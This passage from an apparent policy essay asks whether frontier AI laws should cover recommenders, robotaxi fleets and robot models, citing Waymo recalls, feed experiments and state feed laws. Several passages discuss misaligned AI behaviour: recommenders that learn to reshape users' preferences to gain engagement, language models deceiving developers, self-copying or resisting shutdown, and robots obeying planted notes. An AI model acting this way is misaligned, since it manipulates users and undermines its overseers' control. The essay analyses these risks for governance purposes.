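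A software flaw can also affect every car in a fleet without stopping them all at once. Waymo has repeatedly recalled its cars over such flaws.

| Recall | Cars | What some cars did | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Drove past stopped school buses | In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing the software fix |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flooded roads | Another car entered a flooded street in Atlanta |
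| June 2026 | 3,871 | Passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones | More cars entered closed lanes in the autumn |
| November 2026 | About 4,500 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo must satisfy California before its driverless cars can return to the state's freeways |

The school-bus review and the June figure come from UA.News' *Waymo暂停美国高速公路自动驾驶出租车服务*, and the Atlanta case comes from Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan reports that Waymo recalled the cars again in November over junctions where police direct traffic by hand.

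A recall covers every car that shares a flaw, but far fewer misbehave. In the autumn, 11 of about 4,500 Waymo cars entered closed lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive to keep them away from closures. Waymo said those three hurt nobody and hit nothing.

Even so, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard to public safety", partly because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. The ban was much narrower than China's permit freeze, since it affected one company and one type of road.

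A flaw shared across a fleet can go unnoticed until the cars meet particular weather or road conditions. In May, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. On 18 November, at least two cars blocked traffic in floodwater during a storm in San Francisco, and Waymo suspended service there too.

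### Which part failed?

The recalls concern faults in how the cars drive. The fault described in the June notice was that the driving software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fault came from a trained network and how much from maps or hand-written rules. Infobae notes that Waymo's pre-made maps can be out of date when a road crew moves the cones.

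The San Francisco failure was mostly organisational. The cars could usually cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, but Waymo had set them to request confirmation and didn't have enough staff to respond. Koopman called it an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. If Zhu is right about Wuhan, the fault there was in the communications link, and the driving model may have worked as designed.

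Testing a driving model in simulated floods could reveal the flaw behind the May recall, but it would miss an understaffed help desk or a server that thousands of cars depend on, however much compute went into the model. To find those faults, a regulator has to examine the whole service, and preferably make the company practise losing its network or half its remote staff.

### Remote compromise

An attacker who gained control of a fleet's shared systems could deliberately cause a correlated failure. In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They cut its power in traffic, and at low speed they could disable its brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners had to install the fix from a USB stick or visit a dealer, but the mobile operator blocked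 the route the researchers had used, which protected cars whose owners did nothing.

Carmakers can now deliver fixes much faster by sending them over the air. This also makes the update system a valuable target for attackers, which is one reason for the UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates.

Researchers have since found similar problems in robots. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a flaw in several models from the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 humanoid. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then take over other vulnerable robots nearby. An attack could spread through a warehouse this way without an internet connection. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems and would release updates. Earlier that year the same researchers had found an undocumented remote-access service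 in Unitree's Go1 robot dog.

No public evidence shows that attackers have ever taken over a large fleet of moving cars or robots. The known malicious cases are small:

- In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, disabled more than 100 customers' cars through a system the dealership used against people who missed payments.
- In 2024 attackers took over robot vacuum cleaners made by Ecovacs in several US cities and shouted abuse through their speakers.

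This record is only partly reassuring, because most cars still have a driver who can brake and large driverless fleets are only a few years old.

#### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

A manufacturer could also misuse its legitimate access, or its government could force it to. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that Yutong could remotely access the bus's control systems to update them, and could in theory stop the bus. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had done so.

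The US Department of Commerce addressed this risk in a rule it issued in January 2025. The rule covers two kinds of technology in passenger vehicles: the systems that connect a car to outside networks, and automated-driving software. It works in stages:

1. From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from suppliers with a sufficient link to China or Russia.
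2. From the same model year, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new cars with these technologies in the United States, even if they build them there.
3. From model year 2030, the ban extends to connectivity hardware.

Carmakers and importers must declare each year that they comply with the rule. It excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds and doesn't cover robots, so a warehouse can still buy a Unitree humanoid.

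The rule bans technology by origin, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. A reasonable argument for this is that a security test can find a careless mistake but can't rule out that a supplier will send a harmful update next year. But the rule does nothing about mistakes by trusted suppliers. It would not have stopped Fiat Chrysler from selling the vulnerable Jeeps or prevented the San Francisco failure.

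### Ways to limit the damage

**Staged updates.** A company can send a new version to a few cars first and watch them. Suppose it updates 40 cars out of 4,000 and each drives 16 hours a day. After three days they have driven 1,920 hours, enough to be 95 per cent sure of catching any fault that appears more often than about once in 640 hours. A fault that appears once in 100,000 hours would have only a 2 per cent chance of showing up in the trial, but would occur about once every day and a half across the full fleet. The trial would also miss a fault in handling flooded roads if it didn't rain during those three days.

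If half a fleet ran a different driving system, a single bug might stop only half the cars. The company would have to pay for two systems, though, and each would have less driving data to learn from. The two systems might still fail in the same situations. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote the same program, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Two neural networks trained on similar recordings could easily share a blind spot. Having several robotaxi companies in one city provides some software diversity without any company running two systems, unless they all rely on the same mobile network.

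**Safe-stop design.** Stopping is a poor response when a hundred cars do it on an expressway, even if it is sensible for a single car with a problem. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that Apollo Go's "safe stop" hadn't properly allowed for a large-scale failure. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes that the standard example of a safe stop has always been on the hard shoulder or otherwise out of traffic. It considers a system that just pauses in a live lane, where a human wouldn't, to be arguably only Level 3. Zhu also thinks the Wuhan cars should have been able to pull over.

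**Local fallback.** A car that loses its network should be able to finish the manoeuvre on its own, or at least get off the road. China may soon require this. Under a draft mandatory standard completed in June 2026, an automated driving system must handle the situation locally when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to the ifeng article from July. However, a car that asks for help less often will make more decisions alone. Waymo's cars were too cautious at dark junctions in December 2025 and too bold at closed lanes the following autumn, and an update that corrects one problem could worsen the other.

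Shared software also lets a company correct thousands of cars with one update, whereas a human driver who learns to avoid a flooded underpass improves only their own driving. Hogan notes that Waymo's November recall kept no taxis off the road, because the repair was entirely a software update. But the benefit depends on the repair being correct. When a Waymo car drove into floodwater in Atlanta after the May update, every car that had installed the update had the same incomplete repair.

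## Whether the risks differ in kind from those of language models

A bad update can strand a robotaxi fleet or send it into floodwater, and a ranker can decide what hundreds of millions of people read. These harms are serious, but frontier AI laws are mostly about other ones. A supporter of the exclusion could argue that this is sensible, because a huge recommender, driving policy or robot controller is dangerous in a different way from a huge language model. Set out as premises, the argument is:

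1. Frontier AI laws exist to prevent mass-casualty weapons, serious cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model.
2. A model can contribute to those harms only if it has knowledge that transfers to new purposes, or if it can act in open-ended ways.
3. Rankers, driving policies and robot controllers have neither.
4. Extra training compute therefore doesn't make them more likely to cause those harms, and a compute threshold has no reason to include them.

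The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they hold for some laws and some systems much better than for others.

### The harms the laws name

The state laws fit the argument that the risks differ in kind. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and escape from control, and nothing a recommender does resembles any of these.

The EU's list is longer. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names four risks that providers should always assess. One is harmful manipulation, the deliberate distortion of what large numbers of people believe or do. A feed that shifted an electorate's opinions would fit that description at least as well as a chatbot would. In the EU, then,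 a supporter of the exclusion also has to show that rankers don't manipulate people, or that they do so in an importantly different way.

The protein model ESM3 is a counterexample to the claim that only transferable knowledge is dangerous, because its narrow knowledge could help someone cause harm. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a model is dangerous only if it has learned something that bears on one of the listed harms. Rankers and driving policies still don't count as dangerous under this claim, because rankers learn who clicks on what and driving policies learn how traffic moves.

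### What feed experiments have found

Whether feeds manipulate people is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it in several large experiments, mostly in the United States and mostly about politics. They often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. To compare results from different surveys, they use standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

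The largest experiments took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with posts in date order for some participants. The participants were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranked feed but ranked all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower.

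Other researchers worked without the platforms' help, mainly on X, which was still called Twitter until July 2023:

- Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected the ten posts that Twitter's ranker would have shown each person first, along with the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, and asked about every one.
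- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid people to stay on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one.
- Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence, and the extension moved posts with at least four signs down the feed. In a parallel experiment it added such posts instead.
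- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension to test five rankings meant to reduce division, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once.

| Study | Participants and length | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 44,000 on two apps; three months in 2020 | Less time on the apps; no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes |
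| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377; three months in 2020 | No measurable effect on eight attitudes |
| Milli and colleagues | 806; two weeks in February 2023 | Ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other side (0.24 SD) than the newest posts |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965; seven weeks in 2023 | Switching the ranked feed on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD towards conservative positions; switching it off did nothing |
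| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256; ten days in 2024 | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (on a scale of 100) with less hostile content, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386; six months in 2024–25 | Polarization fell by 0.03 SD |

The null results from Meta don't rule out a small effect. Nyhan and colleagues could exclude only effects of 0.12 SD or more, and the effect that Stray and colleagues found is less than a quarter of that, so both results can be right.

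The ranker that Guess and colleagues studied was also unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook temporarily changed its feed after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. According to University College Dublin, where one of these critics works, the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent and overlapped with much of the experiment. The study therefore partly compared a date-ordered feed with a ranker that Facebook had temporarily changed to limit misinformation.

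Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that stable political attitudes, as measured in surveys, rarely shift after short-term product changes of any kind. A new study from the same collaboration also had a null result. It found that most users rarely see untrustworthy sources and that removing them didn't measurably change beliefs. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) warns that platforms may use the study to clear themselves of blame.

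Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for the null results. When they moved people from the chronological feed to the ranked one, those people began to follow conservative activists whom X's algorithm promoted. People who were on the ranked feed from the start had presumably already followed such accounts, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts after the researchers switched the algorithm off. If so, removing a ranker would reveal little about the effects it had already had.

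People switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalty and affective polarization did not change. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. But only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

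The other positive results are also fragile. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Piccardi and colleagues' warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it only just excludes zero. Removing hostile posts made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments in which slanted recommendations on YouTube had little effect.

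The experiments suggest that a feed changes the average user's politics slightly or not at all over a few months. But a shift of 0.12 SD across a large electorate could matter, and none of these studies could measure what happens when a platform changes everybody's feed. Milli and colleagues note that rankers also influence which posts people write, an effect that an experiment on a few thousand users leaves out.

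### Who can misuse a ranker

The larger risk may be deliberate misuse by an operator. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), the preprint of the Twitter audit, lists the accounts that gained most from the ranking. Elon Musk, who had bought the company four months earlier, came first with a score of 1,236, and the runner-up scored 144. The figures don't show whether anyone adjusted the ranker in his favour.

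*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to Facebook posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78 per cent over that period, while reactions to non-news pages rose. The study attributes the fall to Facebook's ranking decisions because it found no matching drop in the supply of news, the number of Facebook users or their interest in news.

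Piccardi and colleagues' experiments also show how easily someone could use a depolarizing tool to polarize people instead. Their extension made people 2.1 degrees warmer by pushing down about 85 hostile posts per person per day. Adding about 11 a day made people 2.5 degrees colder. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants and wide margins of error. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no change in their feeds. A platform's owner could describe the posts to favour in plain words and have a language model score the whole feed.

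None of this depended on the size of the ranker. No experiment varied the model's training compute, and the researchers changed people's attitudes by using a separate, much simpler program to reorder the posts the platform had chosen. The claim that extra compute adds no danger therefore holds up fairly well here. But if posts that provoke anger get more engagement, a larger model that predicts engagement more accurately might find more of them, a possibility nobody seems to have tested.

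### Recommenders that learn to change their users

The theory of user tampering gives a different reason for concern, closer to what people mean by losing control of an AI system. Most rankers predict a person's response to the next item, but a developer can instead use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over weeks or months. If what people see also changes what they like, the system may get the most engagement by changing their preferences.

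Suppose a user clicks on 50 per cent of gardening videos and 40 per cent of angry political ones. Each political video the user sees raises their chance of clicking on the next one by 5 percentage points, up to 90 per cent. Their chance of clicking on a gardening video stays at 50 per cent.

| Number of videos shown | Expected clicks, all gardening | Expected clicks, all politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
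| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 15.25 |

A recommender that looks one video ahead shows gardening, while one that plans for 20 videos shows politics from the start. The second gets fewer clicks early on, but politics makes the user easier to please later. It picks the sequence of videos with the most estimated clicks, without any instruction to radicalise the user or any concept of politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender on simulated users with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates the long-term value of each action. The recommender learned to change the users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that remedies for similar problems elsewhere won't work here. If a robot learns to tamper with its own reward signal, engineers can try to put the signal out of its reach. A recommender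 can't be kept away from the user, because the user is both the source of the reward and the person the system is meant to serve.

Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a partial remedy. They learn a model of how users' preferences respond to recommendations, and use it to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences before its release. They compare the predicted shifts with ones they regard as safe, for example by estimating how much users would value the recommendations given the preferences they started with, or given those they would have developed under random recommendations. They then penalise the system in training for straying too far from the safe shifts. This worked in their simulations, but they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for human preferences, so nobody can check directly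 whether the user model is right.

There are good objections to the theory. Both papers rely on simulated users, and a system will be rewarded for changing those users' tastes if the simulation makes them easy to change. Most rankers with public designs optimize only one step ahead. X's Phoenix, for example, predicts 19 reactions to a single post, and the reinforcement learning in OpenOneRec rewards only the right item. Newspapers, teachers and friends also change what people like, so a law against preference change would need some way to identify the bad kind, and random recommendations are a strange standard for doing so.

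Platforms test competing rankers on live users and keep the ones that bring people back, as Milli and colleagues describe. A company that does this for years is optimising for the long term, even if each model predicts only the next click, which weakens the reply that the models are short-sighted. Their audit also suggests that what keeps people engaged can differ from what they prefer. People rated the political posts that Twitter's ranker chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, although Twitter's own tests had found that the ranker kept people on the site for longer.

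Even a recommender that had learned to tamper with its users would differ from a language model that had escaped control. People fear that a language model might deceive its developers, copy itself elsewhere or resist being turned off. A recommender has no way to do any of this, and its owner can replace it in minutes. The two cases would be similar in that training produces a harmful strategy that nobody intended and that may be hard to spot from outside. Gauthier and colleagues' results also suggest that users changed by a recommender may not change back.

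### Cars, fleets and robots that plan in words

A stolen driving policy would give an attacker an ability that most adults already have, whereas a language model's help with a pathogen would give them a very rare one. This seems a better reason to treat driving models differently than the usual one, that a car can do only limited harm because it can hit only what is near it. That limit holds for accidents, but it is quite high for deliberate attacks. In Nice in 2016, a man driving a lorry killed 86 people without any help from software.

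A fault shared by a whole fleet can injure more people than a fault in one vehicle. Suppose an update makes each of 4,000 robotaxis seriously injure someone once per 1,000 hours of driving, on average. At 16 hours a day, the fleet would injure 64 people on the first day, more than the 50 in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. An error that frequent is easy to find, since a three-day trial on 40 cars would have an 85 per cent chance of revealing it. A fault that appears only in a storm, or an attack on the update system, could still injure 50 people in a day, but either could also happen to a fleet that runs a small model.

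Robot models are harder for the exclusion argument, because the claim that they lack both transferable knowledge and open-ended action is false for some of them. Suppose someone asks a robot to tidy a laboratory. A controller trained on one task can only repeat it. A VLA that plans in language breaks the request into steps, drawing on whatever its language model learned from the web, and then tries to carry them out. This changes several things:

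- The person giving the instruction chooses the goal, so anyone who can talk to the robot can misuse it. A path-only driving policy takes no instructions beyond a destination.
- The robot can use knowledge that nobody taught it for the job, including knowledge its developer would rather it didn't have.
- Text in the scene might work as an instruction. A robot that reads labels could obey a note that a stranger has stuck to a cupboard.

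Planning in language also has an advantage, since another program can read each planned step and block one like "pour the bleach into the acid" before the arm moves. This helps only if the robot does what the text describes, and a model trained to produce both the plan and the movements may not always make them match.

At present, the robots' clumsiness limits the danger more than any safeguard does. A robot that succeeds at 70 per cent of unfamiliar steps will finish a ten-step procedure about 3 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds at 95 per cent would finish it about 60 per cent of the time. Dangerous laboratory work needs manual skill that a novice can't get from written instructions alone, but that a reliable robot might supply. A general robot model would then contribute to one of the harms that frontier AI laws list, and would be riskier than its language model alone, a possibility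 missing from the exclusion argument.

### The four kinds of system compared

In the table, "driving policies" means models that output only a path, and "robot models" means vision-language-action models (VLAs) that still understand language. A recommender built from a language model would belong partly in the last column.

| | Recommender | Driving policy | Robot model | General language model |
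|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can misuse it | Mainly the platform that runs it, or a government that can put pressure on the platform; outsiders can game it with posts and advertisements | The operator, or an attacker who gets into the fleet's systems | Anyone who can give it instructions, plus attackers | Anyone with access, including ordinary customers |
| Can someone copy and repurpose it? | Copying is possible but nearly pointless without the platform's users and data | Only for vehicles with similar sensors | Partly: companies already adapt one model to many robots | Yes, for almost any task on almost any suitable computer |
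| Worst credible harm | A deliberate tilt in public opinion, or compulsive use and other damage to health among millions | Dozens or hundreds of casualties, or a paralysed city | Injuries to people nearby; later perhaps hands-on help with a weapon | Help with a weapon that kills thousands or more; a major cyberattack; a model outside anyone's control |
| Speed of spread | Minutes to change the feed, weeks or longer to change opinions | Minutes to hours after an update or attack | As fast as the update, but limited by the number of robots | Minutes for a copy or a cyberattack, months for a weapon |
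| Can people undo it? | The ranking, yes; opinions and habits, perhaps not | The fleet can stop; injuries are permanent | As for cars | A company can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall published weights |
| Who bears the harm | Users, and everyone else if it affects an election | Passengers and other road users | Workers, households and bystanders | Often people who have never used the model |

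### Kind or degree

The clearest difference in kind is that a copy of a frontier language model is dangerous by itself. A thief could remove its safeguards and use it for a very wide range of tasks, whereas a stolen copy of GEM would only be a very good predictor of how Meta's users respond to Meta's advertisements.

Another difference in kind is who is likely to misuse the model. Frontier AI laws largely assume that the developer has to stop other people from misusing it, which the developer can try to do by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious customers and guarding the weights. With a recommender, the most likely wrongdoer is the developer or its owner, and refusals and guarded weights don't stop an owner from having his own posts ranked at the top.

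The risks of driving models differ from those of language models more in degree than in kind. A fleet-wide failure could injure a great many people, but unlike a pathogen, it couldn't spread beyond the fleet. The difference is smaller still for robots that keep a working language model, and it will shrink as those robots become more reliable. The argument that the risks differ in kind supports leaving narrow controllers, such as a model that only welds, out of frontier AI law, but it gives no reason to leave out robots as a class.

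The risk of manipulation also differs only in degree. Although a chatbot writes a message for one person and a ranker selects from messages that other people wrote, both can push a population in a direction someone has chosen. Field evidence on feeds points to small effects, but it comes from rankers optimized for engagement. Nobody has run an experiment on a ranker whose owner is trying to win an election, and ethics boards would probably not approve one.

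Two objections to the exclusion argument remain. First, it takes the laws' list of harms as given, so at most it shows that rankers and driving policies fit that list poorly. It doesn't show that their own harms are smaller, or that legislators were right to limit the list to those harms. Second, the argument depends on what a model has learned, while the laws' test is whether the model is general. The two tests give the same answer for an ad ranker or a path-only driving policy but different answers for a protein model, and they could also differ for a robot model trained on laboratory work that had lost its other language abilities.

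## Sector regulators or one law for all large models

A single law for all very large models would need a regulator able to assess recommender feeds, self-driving cars and robot arms. The current sector-by-sector approach needs a competent regulator in each sector, and the United States doesn't have one for recommender feeds.

### What sector regulators do well

Sector regulators know the product and see how it behaves in use. NHTSA noticed that driverless cars were blocking ambulances because it watches traffic. An office that tests chatbots for knowledge of pathogens would have had no reason to look. But a regulator that understands cars may not understand models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate the cybersecurity, biological, surveillance and loss-of-control risks of frontier models. Those risks matter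 little for a car, but a robot that plans in language could bring some of them into a warehouse, where inspectors mostly know about machine guards and emergency stops.

Sector regulators can take a product out of use. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways two days after three of them entered closed lanes. SB 53 relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation and does not authorize recalls. But recalls usually come after somebody has been hurt or nearly hurt.

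Leaving each product to one regulator also spares companies from meeting two sets of rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, complained at a Washington panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do so. His example was a conflict between state laws, but a robot maker with two regulators could face the same problem. Lawmakers can reduce the overlap by letting one filing satisfy both regulators. The AI Act does something similar for models inside very large platforms, but a platform might then never test its model for dangerous abilities.

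### What one law would add

The best argument for one law covering all large models is that it could reach systems with no sector regulator. But coverage achieves little unless the law's duties suit those systems. The owner of a recommender feed, for example, could comply with every frontier AI law in the United States without looking at how long children spend on the app at night.

A compute threshold could also alert a regulator to a model before release. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this was fairly easy while developers improved models mainly through bigger training runs, a period it says may be ending. Governments could see who was buying chips and energy, and could roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. That prediction was about general models. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* claims more carefully that compute correlates strongly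 with capabilities "for a given type of AI model". A regulator that learned of a ranker trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could infer that it predicted clicks very well, but could infer little about its other capabilities.

The remaining argument for a central body is that few people can evaluate large models, and it could hire them so that many agencies don't have to compete for them. Lawfare describes one version, a self-regulatory organisation like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its rules would have the force of law, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that industry would capture it, and Lawfare's answer is to design its governance carefully. The organisation would bind "frontier AI developers", so the owner of a huge ranker would not be covered unless the definition changed. A body that did cover feeds, cars and robots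 would also have to hire specialists in each, and would end up with sector regulators inside it.

### Compute thresholds and their critics

Heim and Koessler, who want compute to serve only as a first filter, also discuss separate thresholds for particular domains. Biden's order set one for biological models. A threshold for recommender models would need some evidence that their harm grows with training compute, and no feed experiment has tested whether it does.

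The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to fixed compute thresholds altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so thresholds written into law are likely to fail. It lists three ways to increase capability without increasing recorded training compute: using compute when the model answers, distilling a large model into a small one, and fine-tuning an existing model.

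These objections apply to some narrow systems more than others. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could match one above it if its user lets it compute for long enough. It also points out that a threshold that counted this extra compute would depend on how people use a model, which is much harder to check in advance. A feed can't compute for long because it has to rank posts in a fraction of a second, and neither can a car that is about to hit something, but a robot that plans in words could. Distillation matters more for feeds, since Meta already relies on it.

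Compute thresholds also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and warns that these numbers could strain regulators. Including recommender and driving models would add to the regulators' workload.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace fixed numerical thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop with industry and update. This would handle narrow models more sensibly than a generality test. It would exclude an ad ranker, which can't help anyone make a weapon, but might include a protein model like ESM3, which could. However, someone would have to test a model to know whether the definition covers it, which is impossible before the model is built.

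*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI statutes cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Regulators then wouldn't have to decide where one model ends and the next begins, which is hard for a system like GEM that never stops training. The proposal leaves open whether a company that builds only rankers should count as a frontier developer. Most of this literature is about general models, and the paper on ESM3 is a rare exception.

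### Who regulates feeds in the United States

No federal agency has rules on how a platform ranks content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, but most oversight comes from states and juries.

California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors feeds built from their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that arranging a feed is free speech. On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the contested provisions. He reasoned that a company makes a value judgment when it bans self-harm content, but that a ranker that predicts clicks is "merely a mirror" of users' interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The digital rights group EFF disagrees, and Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First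 Amendment Rights*, argues that the law stops teenagers from receiving what other users have to say.

Under Davila's distinction, if a feed gets less constitutional protection because it only predicts clicks, one that its owner tilts towards his own opinions might get more. The most worrying misuse of a ranker could then be the hardest to regulate.

The other state laws go further or have got further in court:

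- California's AB 1709 bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, with fines of up to $50,000 per affected child, according to Silberling, in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*. Parents can't consent to an exception, TikTok complains. The three companies sued on 4 November, as Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026) reports. The state told a judge on 3 December that it won't delay the law, which takes effect on 1 January (Atkins (2026), in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).
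- Florida bans accounts for children under 14 on platforms that combine algorithms with features such as infinite scroll. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the state enforce this in October because the law probably doesn't depend on what posts say, according to CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*.
- Georgia requires parental consent for accounts held by under-16s. A day after the Florida ruling, the same court lifted an injunction against Georgia's law. It also rejected a finding that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, overrode part of it, according to the state's press release in Valdosta Today's *Georgia Wins Appeal in Legal Battle Over Social Media Parental Consent Law* (2026).

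The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, will probably hear the appeal over SB 976 next spring, so the two courts could still disagree. All four laws protect only children, so they don't cover adults' feeds or the advertisements that a model like GEM selects for those feeds.

In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed her mental health problems on using their apps as a child. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days.

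No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. In the next case, Meta settled with both teenagers, one of them after jury selection had begun, which left Snap as the only defendant (The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026)). Snap then settled too (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026)). The companies also settled the first federal case brought by a school district, and the next is due in January 2027 (Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group).

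A $6 million award is about what Meta earns from advertising in 16 minutes, so the number of cases matters more. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 pending claims against the four largest companies. If every claimant won $6 million, which is very unlikely, the total would be about $59 billion.

Nearly every state settled its claims against Meta in August for up to $18 billion over ten years. At $1.8 billion a year, the payments would be just under 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 advertising revenue. $5.3 billion of the total depends on TikTok and YouTube making similar agreements. The settlement also requires design changes that resemble duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised (Schulze 2026), and an independent auditor will check whether the changes work, according to Oregon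 Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*. But the settlement binds only Meta. Suits by individuals and school districts continue, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes.

Lawsuits can therefore change a feed, but slowly and one company at a time. Juries hear how the product affected one person, and little about the size of the ranking model.

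### Federal preemption in December 2026

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. As of early December no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general, although the Trump administration has tried other routes for a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main ones:

- An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and cut states with "onerous" laws off from some broadband funding.
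- A White House framework in March asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one before any court ruled on it.

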